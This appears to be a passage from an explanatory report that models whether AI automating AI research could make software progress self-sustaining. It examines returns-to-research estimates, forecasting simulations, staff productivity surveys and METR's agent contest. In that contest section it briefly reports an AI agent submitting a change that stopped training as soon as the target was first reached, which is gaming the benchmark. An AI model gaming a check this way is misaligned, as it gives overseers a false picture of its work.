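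If *r* stayed above 1, efficiency would become infinite within a finite time. In the faster version of the toy model, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Since no software can be infinitely efficient, *r* can't stay above 1 forever.

### How quickly progress speeds up or slows down

The time that a doubling takes is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so each doubling of *A* multiplies it by 2 to the power of β − λ. Replacing β with λ/*r* gives

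$$\frac{\text{next doubling time}}{\text{last doubling time}} = 2^{\lambda\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

With no parallelization penalty, λ is 1 and the factor is $2^{1/r-1}$. Eth and Davidson work through two cases in which the first doubling takes a month. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With an *r* of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the first five take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

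A parallelization penalty makes both the acceleration and the slowdown more gradual. The last column below uses a λ of 0.3, the median in Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's simulation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025). They get 0.3 by multiplying a λ of 0.6 by a weight of one half on labor, because experimental compute stays fixed.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last, λ = 1 | The same with λ = 0.3 |
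|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

For a given *r*, λ doesn't affect whether progress speeds up, but it greatly affects how soon anyone would notice. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, but it can be slow in the first case and fast in the second. Suppose *r* is 1.2, λ is 0.3 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings then take more than four years, and the tenth still takes over four months. Eth and Davidson's "fizzle", with an *r* of 0.7, produces five doublings, a 32-fold gain, in 300 days. They very roughly compare that gain to a year of recent progress from hardware and software combined, except that the gain would start from AI systems already able to do all AI research.

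### What the step from past data assumes

According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, under the conventional model, the returns needed to make software progress self-sustaining can be inferred directly from historical growth rates. This inference relies on several assumptions that past data can't confirm.

The first assumption is that training efficiency can stand in for the efficiency of running AI researchers. The equation *I* = *cA* requires the efficiency of running them, but most estimates of *r* use training efficiency. Because the two can differ, Epoch AI warns that the *r* = 1 threshold isn't always very meaningful for its own estimates.

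Forethought uses Chinchilla scaling to estimate how gains in training efficiency translate into gains in running efficiency. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for training to a quarter, they might do so by halving both the size of the model and the amount of training text. A model half the size takes half as much compute to run, so running efficiency would double. If the model shrinks by more, the gain could be as large as fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, running efficiency therefore grows at between half and the full rate of training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden use this to lower the computer vision estimate of 1.4 to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that make finished models more efficient to run, such as storing their numbers less precisely or training small models to imitate large ones.

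Treating AI labor like human labor is also a substantial assumption. The historical data come from laboratories that hired more people of roughly similar ability, whereas better software could instead make AI researchers faster or smarter. With a λ of 0.6 and ignoring compute, doubling the number of copies makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling the speed at which each copy thinks makes it twice as fast. Forethought counts any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This definition is consistent, but using it requires knowing how many copies a smarter one is worth. Cunningham and colleagues think that both this and the differences between AI and human researchers are poorly understood.

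The estimate must also assume a fixed stock of chips, as the thought experiment does. If efficiency gains don't reduce the compute each experiment needs, the figure to compare with 1 is the return to labor alone, which is 0.32 in Ho and Whitfill's example.

Finally, *r* must fall to zero as software approaches its limits, and past data say little about how far away those are.

### Adjusting the estimates

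Eth and Davidson try to correct for some of these problems. They first raise the estimates for computer vision and other software to roughly 1 to 4, to account for post-training and new capabilities. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because the thought experiment holds hardware fixed. They would put the figure at the lower end if progress needs large experiments, and at the higher end if better prompting and tools can bring large gains.

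Only the starting point of this calculation is a data-based estimate of returns. For post-training, Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single technique often helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a 100-fold increase. But *r* also depends on how much research it took to find these techniques, which the analysis doesn't measure. For capabilities, they point out that new abilities have made AI far more useful than cheaper versions of old ones have, but this is evidence about the value of progress rather than the returns to research. The final halving for fixed hardware is also a judgment.

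The resulting range of 0.5 to 2 is centered on the threshold of 1 on a log scale. Eth and Davidson conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration seems "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed, and that nobody can be confident either way. The range supports their claim about uncertainty better than their claim about likelihood.

Davidson and Houlden make similar adjustments but give a number for each, which makes them easier to check:

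| Step | *r* after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 | Author counts and a measured efficiency trend |
| Add gains in capability (× 2) | 2.8 | Small experiments suggest 1.7, studies of human productivity 2.5 |
| Add post-training (× 1.45) | 4 | Judgment |
| Stop the growth of experimental compute | 3 | Judgment |
| Hold the scale of hardware fixed (× 9/16) | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times |
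| Let returns worsen until 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 | Assumed distance to the limits of software |

The factor of 9/16 is not very firm, though it looks like the firmest of the adjustments. It compares Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month doubling time for image recognition with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, because the second study held the level of performance fixed. But Erdil and Besiroglu's interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so the two results may not differ at all. Holding performance fixed also did not hold hardware fixed, since the training runs that Hernandez and Brown followed kept shrinking. If algorithms help less in small runs, the factor lowers *r* too much.

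For the last step, Davidson and Houlden suppose that software is ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that *r* falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude. Starting from 1.7, *r* falls by 0.17 for every tenfold gain in efficiency, or about 0.5 over the three tenfold gains they expect by 2030.

Changing any one of the larger steps can move *r* across the threshold of 1. Without the doubling for capability, the estimate ends at 0.6. With the 1.7 from the small experiments instead of 2, it ends at almost exactly 1, and without the factor of 9/16 it ends at 2.1. Davidson and Houlden separately estimate 1 to 2 for running efficiency, which leaves capability out, and take this to mean that *r* is still fairly likely to exceed 1. However, that estimate omits the last three steps in the table, which would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for an *r* above 1 on fixed hardware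 therefore depends heavily on how much better AI researchers get, not just on how many more of them the chips can run.

### How forecasting models use the number

In the simulation, Davidson and Houlden draw the starting value of *r* uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. Values above 1 cover 58% of that range, so their estimate of about a 60% chance of an acceleration follows directly from the range they chose.

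They find a 57% chance that the software improvements alone would produce at least three years' worth of recent AI progress in one year, and an 18% chance that they would produce at least ten years' worth. They assume hardware contributed half of recent AI progress, so matching three years of it with software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

Most of that speed could come from the initial speed-up rather than later acceleration. The simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume that this immediately speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. With an *r* of 1, progress would stay eight times as fast, so one year would produce eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress.

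The size of the initial jump is also uncertain. Five researchers estimated that AI progress overall would speed up by a factor of 2 to 20, while a simple economic calculation suggested a factor of 15 for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements.

At the median settings, the acceleration is mild. As software approaches its limits, *r* falls from 1.2, reaching 1 about a sixth of the way there on a logarithmic scale. The simulation's formulas imply that the pace of progress rises by at most about a third before it begins to fall. Dramatic accelerations require both distant limits and an *r* well above the median.

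Davidson and Houlden place those limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated researchers. They assume that training such a system takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, then add guesses about how much better than a brain an ideal learner could be. An ideal learner could do better partly because a person sees very little data for the size of the brain, and much of it is irrelevant to AI research. They reasonably call this distance a massive uncertainty.

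*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, assumes a much lower limit on software progress. Users can set the maximum improvement after 2025 anywhere from 50-fold to 100 million-fold, and the default is 10,000-fold in one part of the documentation and 100,000-fold in another. The growth rate falls in proportion to the distance left to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, so at the halfway point software improves at half the rate it otherwise would.

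GATE's default *r* is 1.25, but the returns to spending in its simulation are only 0.44, too low to make software progress self-sustaining. The model takes a λ of 0.4 from the chess program Stockfish and divides it by 1.25 to get a β of 0.32. Because its research input is money rather than labor, and it assumes that 1% more spending adds only 0.35% more research labor, it lowers λ to 0.14. Dividing 0.14 by 0.32 gives 0.44. Growth can still accelerate in GATE, because AI raises economic output and part of that output pays for more chips and research.

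### A condition with three terms

The simple threshold assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption. They connect efficiency to research through the capability of AI systems, *C*, and obtain a condition with three terms:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{I,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The second term is the percentage increase in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%. The third is the percentage increase in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

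The condition follows from comparing two effects of a 1% gain in efficiency. The gain makes new ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate of efficiency by β%. It also raises capability by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$%, which raises research effort by $\varepsilon_{I,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A}$% and therefore the growth rate by $\lambda \times \varepsilon_{I,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A}$%. Progress accelerates if the second effect is larger, and dividing both by β gives the condition above. The units of capability don't matter, because a scale that doubles $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ halves $\varepsilon_{I,C}$.

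If the last two terms multiply to 1, the condition reduces to *r* > 1. If *r* is 2 and the other two terms multiply to 0.4, the full product is 0.8 and progress slows down. If *r* is 0.7 and the other two multiply to 1.5, the full product is 1.05 and progress speeds up slightly.

Today the second term depends largely on how much of the research AI does. If AI labor makes up 10% of research spending and a better model has the same effect as doubling the number of AI researchers, total research effort rises by only about 7%, compared with 87% if AI labor's share were 90%. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration for 2026, the product of the three terms is still below 1.

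High returns to research are therefore not enough if something else limits what AI researchers can contribute. Tadepalli models research in which some tasks still need people. In the long run, research capacity rises with technology at the slower of two rates: the rate at which better technology expands effective compute, and the rate at which it eases the human bottleneck by shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. If doubling technology doubles effective compute but eases the human bottleneck enough for only 41% more research, the usual *r* has to exceed 2 for progress to sustain itself.

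Experimental compute could impose a stricter limit. Whitfill and Wu show that if labor and compute are complements, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning each improvement makes the next percentage gain easier to find. But then a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

An *r* above 1 isn't necessary either. If more efficient training produces much better AI researchers, research effort can grow faster than efficiency and make up for an *r* below 1. AI can also speed up progress outside software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with feedback through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating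 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. This doesn't show that software could do the same on a fixed stock of chips, but it does mean that progress in software and hardware together might still accelerate even if progress in software alone couldn't.

### Why an acceleration might be brief

The three terms can change as AI improves, so a condition that holds this year may no longer hold next year. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, which could produce a short "growth spurt".

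Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of its original level, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98-fold, and no further improvement can bring it to 2, so overall progress could stall even while progress on that process accelerates.

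Some improvements also have low ceilings. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes many. If the improvements that are easiest to check are mostly the ones with low ceilings, early acceleration will be a poor guide to how long it lasts.

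A more familiar objection is that a company may need months to train each new generation of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson reply that it can use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company could finish a run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden account for training time in their simulation by requiring it to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. In a typical acceleration, the pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five. The results barely change, and the threshold for *r* stays the same.

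An acceleration could also last but be limited to a narrow range of abilities. The feedback loop needs AI systems that are good at improving algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that these systems need not improve equally fast at anything else. Performance on tasks with answers that a computer can check, including much of mathematics and programming, might improve along with algorithm research. Performance on work that depends on scarce data or on judgments that are hard to score could improve much more slowly, even while measured algorithmic efficiency rose faster every month.

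## Can headcount still stand for research effort when AI does part of the work?

Until about 2025, people did nearly all the work of improving algorithms, so headcount was a reasonable proxy for research labor. AI systems now do part of that work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the model in July, describes researchers using it to diagnose failures, run experiments and interpret results. Elsewhere OpenAI credits the model with several efficiency improvements it made on its own. This labor runs on inference compute, and no staff count includes it.

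In the six months before the announcement, the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to internal coding inference grew 100-fold. Internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens processed, grew about 22-fold. OpenAI cautions that these figures alone do not measure research progress.

A share can't exceed 100%, so coding inference took at most 1% of research compute at the start of the period. OpenAI gave neither the starting share nor the final one. Suppose coding inference rose from 0.1% to 10% of a fixed stock of research compute, leaving less for experiments. In the spending-weighted formula that Cunningham and colleagues use, the extra inference adds exactly as much research effort as the lost experiments take away. But the formula values a dollar of inference the same in July as in January, and the most likely reason for the shift is that the models had become better at the work.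 Measuring the gain in research effort therefore requires an estimate of how much the models improved.

### What researchers report

Most of the evidence is self-reported. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Value is the better guide to research effort because the gain in speed can include work that AI makes easy but that hardly matters, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would do.

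When METR asked about other dates, the median respondent estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025 and a twofold gain for March 2026, and expected a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey, so the sample may be far from typical. People are also bad at judging their own gains from AI. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own employees, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

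Methods that depend less on opinion have other problems. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven employees' work with a coding agent and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which the study treats as a soft upper bound on the true gain. Randomized trials should be more reliable, but METR (2026) found its latest one hard to interpret because some developers tended not to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

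Anthropic reported a larger gain in its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic nevertheless put the effect on overall progress at less than twofold, because testing promising ideas still takes compute. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, the fourfold gain implies a speedup of only about 30%.

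Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that outsiders don't know what question the staff answered. Doing this week's tasks four times as fast is worth much less than having every employee think, write and hold meetings at four times the speed. The essay's guess is that Anthropic's gain in the second sense was about 1.55-fold. It also disputes how the speedup was converted into overall progress. With a weight of 0.55 on labor, a true fourfold speedup would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall AI progress would take a labor speedup of little more than fivefold.

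Anthropic's attempts to trace specific discoveries to the model point toward the lower figures. In the first weeks of use, staff credited it with several major research contributions. When the company followed up, each was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

### Two errors in the ratio

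Leaving out AI labor makes *r* too high if AI's contribution is growing. Suppose a laboratory's staff doubles in a year while efficiency triples, so that *r* is 1.6. If AI also went from multiplying each person's output by 1.3 to multiplying it by 2, as METR's respondents estimated, effective labor grew about 3.1-fold and *r* is 0.98. If AI had instead doubled everyone's output in both years, headcount would have grown as fast as effective labor, and *r* would still be 1.6.

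Dividing algorithmic progress by staff growth can greatly overstate people's contribution, even if the pace of progress looks normal. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls internal use of AI "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", though it sees no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. If that is right, progress would have slowed without AI, and the calculation wrongly attributes the difference to people.

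Adding AI labor to the denominator doesn't fully correct the ratio, because a surge in research effort also takes the field off its balanced growth path. Suppose that λ, β and *r* are all 1, and that staff and efficiency have long tripled every year. AI systems then start to contribute, so total effort grows ninefold in the next year while staff triple as before. Efficiency rises fivefold that year. Counting only staff gives an estimate for *r* of ln 5/ln 3, or 1.46, which is above the true value of 1, but counting all effort gives ln 5/ln 9, or 0.73, which is too low because efficiency has not yet caught up with the additional effort.

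Cunningham and colleagues think balanced growth is a reasonable benchmark because past progress has been steady, but they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up its own development. Forecasters therefore have to choose between data from before coding agents, which give a cleaner measure of the returns to human research, and recent data, which describe the kind of research they want to predict but mix several changes together.

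### The 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues mostly choose the older data for the values in their three-term condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number.

For the return to research, they use an *r* of 1, which follows if efficiency and research effort both triple every year (ln 3/ln 3). They acknowledge that the surge in coding inference implies much faster growth in effort today, but they keep the threefold rate because AI labor's share of research spending is probably still low and their efficiency figure dates from 2024.

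The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency uses the relationship between training compute and the index across models. Each doubling of compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points in the index, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The estimate relies on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Algorithmic progress that depends on scale would undermine this assumption.

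The remaining term is how much research effort increases with one more point on the index. The product of all three terms exceeds 1 only if this increase is greater than 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 15%.

To see how close laboratories are to meeting the condition, the paper compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. If AI added roughly nothing to productivity in February 2025 and the staff survey's estimate of a fourfold gain is correct, productivity rose by ln 4/16, or about 9%, per point. To meet the condition, it would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points.

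The conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining depends heavily on the threefold rate of efficiency growth. Cunningham and colleagues list Ho's tenfold estimate but do not run the calibration with it. Using that estimate with their other figures, *r* would rise to ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the required gain would fall to 1/(2.1 × 6.5), or about 7% a point. The observed 9% would then be enough for progress to be self-sustaining. The same is true at any rate above about sevenfold a year, which is well inside Ho's 80% interval.

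Whether progress would be self-sustaining is just as sensitive to the productivity gain. Cunningham and colleagues say that the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and that research output rises by less than productivity on human tasks because labor is only one input. The table multiplies the three terms, assuming research effort triples every year. Progress would be self-sustaining where the product is above 1.

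| Rise in research effort over the 16 points | Gain per point | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 3.5× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (staff survey at face value) | 8.7% | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 2.15× (the same, with a weight of 0.55 on labor) | 4.8% | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 1.27× (Redwood Research's 1.55-fold guess, same weight) | 1.5% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

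Only one cell is above 1, and there is further reason to doubt it. The fourfold gain describes work with Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which appears to be a weaker model than Mythos Preview. In OpenAI's comparison, Mythos Preview scores 78% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and Opus 4.8 scores 69%. If Mythos Preview is at least 19 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain per point falls below the required 7.3%.

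Tenfold growth is also hard to reconcile with the slope of 6.5, because it would add 15 points to the index every year on its own. Opus 4.8 came out more than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored 16 points higher, so little or none of that gain would be due to growth in training compute.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points would have raised productivity by 17%, which is above even the stricter threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

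They also offer a way to estimate the missing term without asking anyone about productivity. The term equals AI labor's share of research spending multiplied by how much one more point improves each AI worker. Older estimates they cite imply that one more point is worth as much as having 15% to 30% more AI workers. AI labor would therefore have to be at least half of research spending to reach the 15% threshold, or about a quarter if *r* is 2.1. OpenAI could show how close it is to the threshold by publishing the share that grew 100-fold.

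### What money spent on agents buys

Another way to value AI labor is to give agents a budget and see what they achieve. METR (2026) did this in July with the NanoGPT contest, whose contributors have cut training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget.

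METR started six models from a March 2026 record in a contest to speed up model training, gave each up to 32 advanced chips, and spent up to $10,000 on a run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when rechecked. The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, sped up training by about 1.5% and 1%. At a human cost of $2,500 for each 1%, the same gains would have taken $3,300 and $2,300 of human labor, compared with about $250,000 over the whole contest. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. One of the rejected changes stopped training the first time the model reached the target.

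The horizons depend strongly on the assumed price of human work. If each 1% costs $1,000, they fall to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. The agents' setup was wasteful, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have led to much larger gains.

The shape of the curves is more informative than the dollar figures. Agents made cheap gains early, and then each further gain cost more. METR compares this to apple picking, in which agents quickly strip the low branches but can't reach the high ones. Running the same agent twice therefore doesn't produce twice the improvement. If this is generally true, AI labor can't be converted into researchers at a fixed rate, because an agent may be worth several people for the first hundred dollars spent and almost nobody after the first few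 thousand.

Surprisingly, as contributors cut training time from three minutes to one and a half, the human labor needed for each 1% reduction hardly changed. This implies a β close to zero and, taken literally, an enormous *r*. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The earliest records cost only about $200 for each 1% reduction, mostly because contributors were importing techniques others had already invented. The labor estimates are also rough, because they rely on interviews with two contributors and on a language model's guesses, which matched the contributors' own figures only weakly.

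Newer agents probably do better. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that METR had left out GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. On a NanoGPT test in OpenAI's own suite, GPT-5.5 scored 2.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.7% and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 14.5%. METR later tried Claude Mythos 5.1 on a budget version of the contest and found it markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, according to Anthropic's September system card. METR thinks Anthropic may plausibly have trained its models for similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on tests of open-ended research and conceptual argument. A speed contest gives quick, unambiguous feedback, which METR suspects much real AI research lacks.

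### Measurements that could replace headcount

The laboratories could settle several of these questions with data they probably have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish staff numbers by role, the training compute of recent models, efficiency at several scales, and total research spending with a price index that each laboratory would construct itself. They also ask for compute spending divided among training, experiments and AI research labor, and they found no public data on the last of these. Secrecy is an obstacle. Anthropic, for example, tracks its own pace of research but redacts many of the indicators from its public reports because they are sensitive.

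A survey of research managers would be less informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. If the answers are 1.25, 1.6 and 2 times as much, the product of the first two equals the third, so fixed weights describe the team well, with about a third of the weight on labor. If the answers are 1.1, 1.2 and 2, researchers and compute are strong complements, and adding AI labor to a fixed stock of chips will soon stop helping. METR also recommends asking managers about gains from AI, because managers may judge an employee's contribution more soberly than the employee does.

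Managers can still be wrong, so the randomized compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill proposed would give better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues would also randomize the amount of labor. They admit that this is expensive and suggest reducing the cost by using AI labor instead of human labor. An experiment with AI labor would also measure its returns directly, without assuming they match the returns to human labor.

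They also want a randomized trial of how much productivity rises when a model becomes more capable. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one. Everyone would still have AI, so fewer people would have a reason to abandon their tasks, as developers did in METR's trial. The productivity gain per ECI point would be the difference in log output between the two groups of teams, divided by the difference in ECI points between the two models. The calibration had to take this figure from a staff survey.
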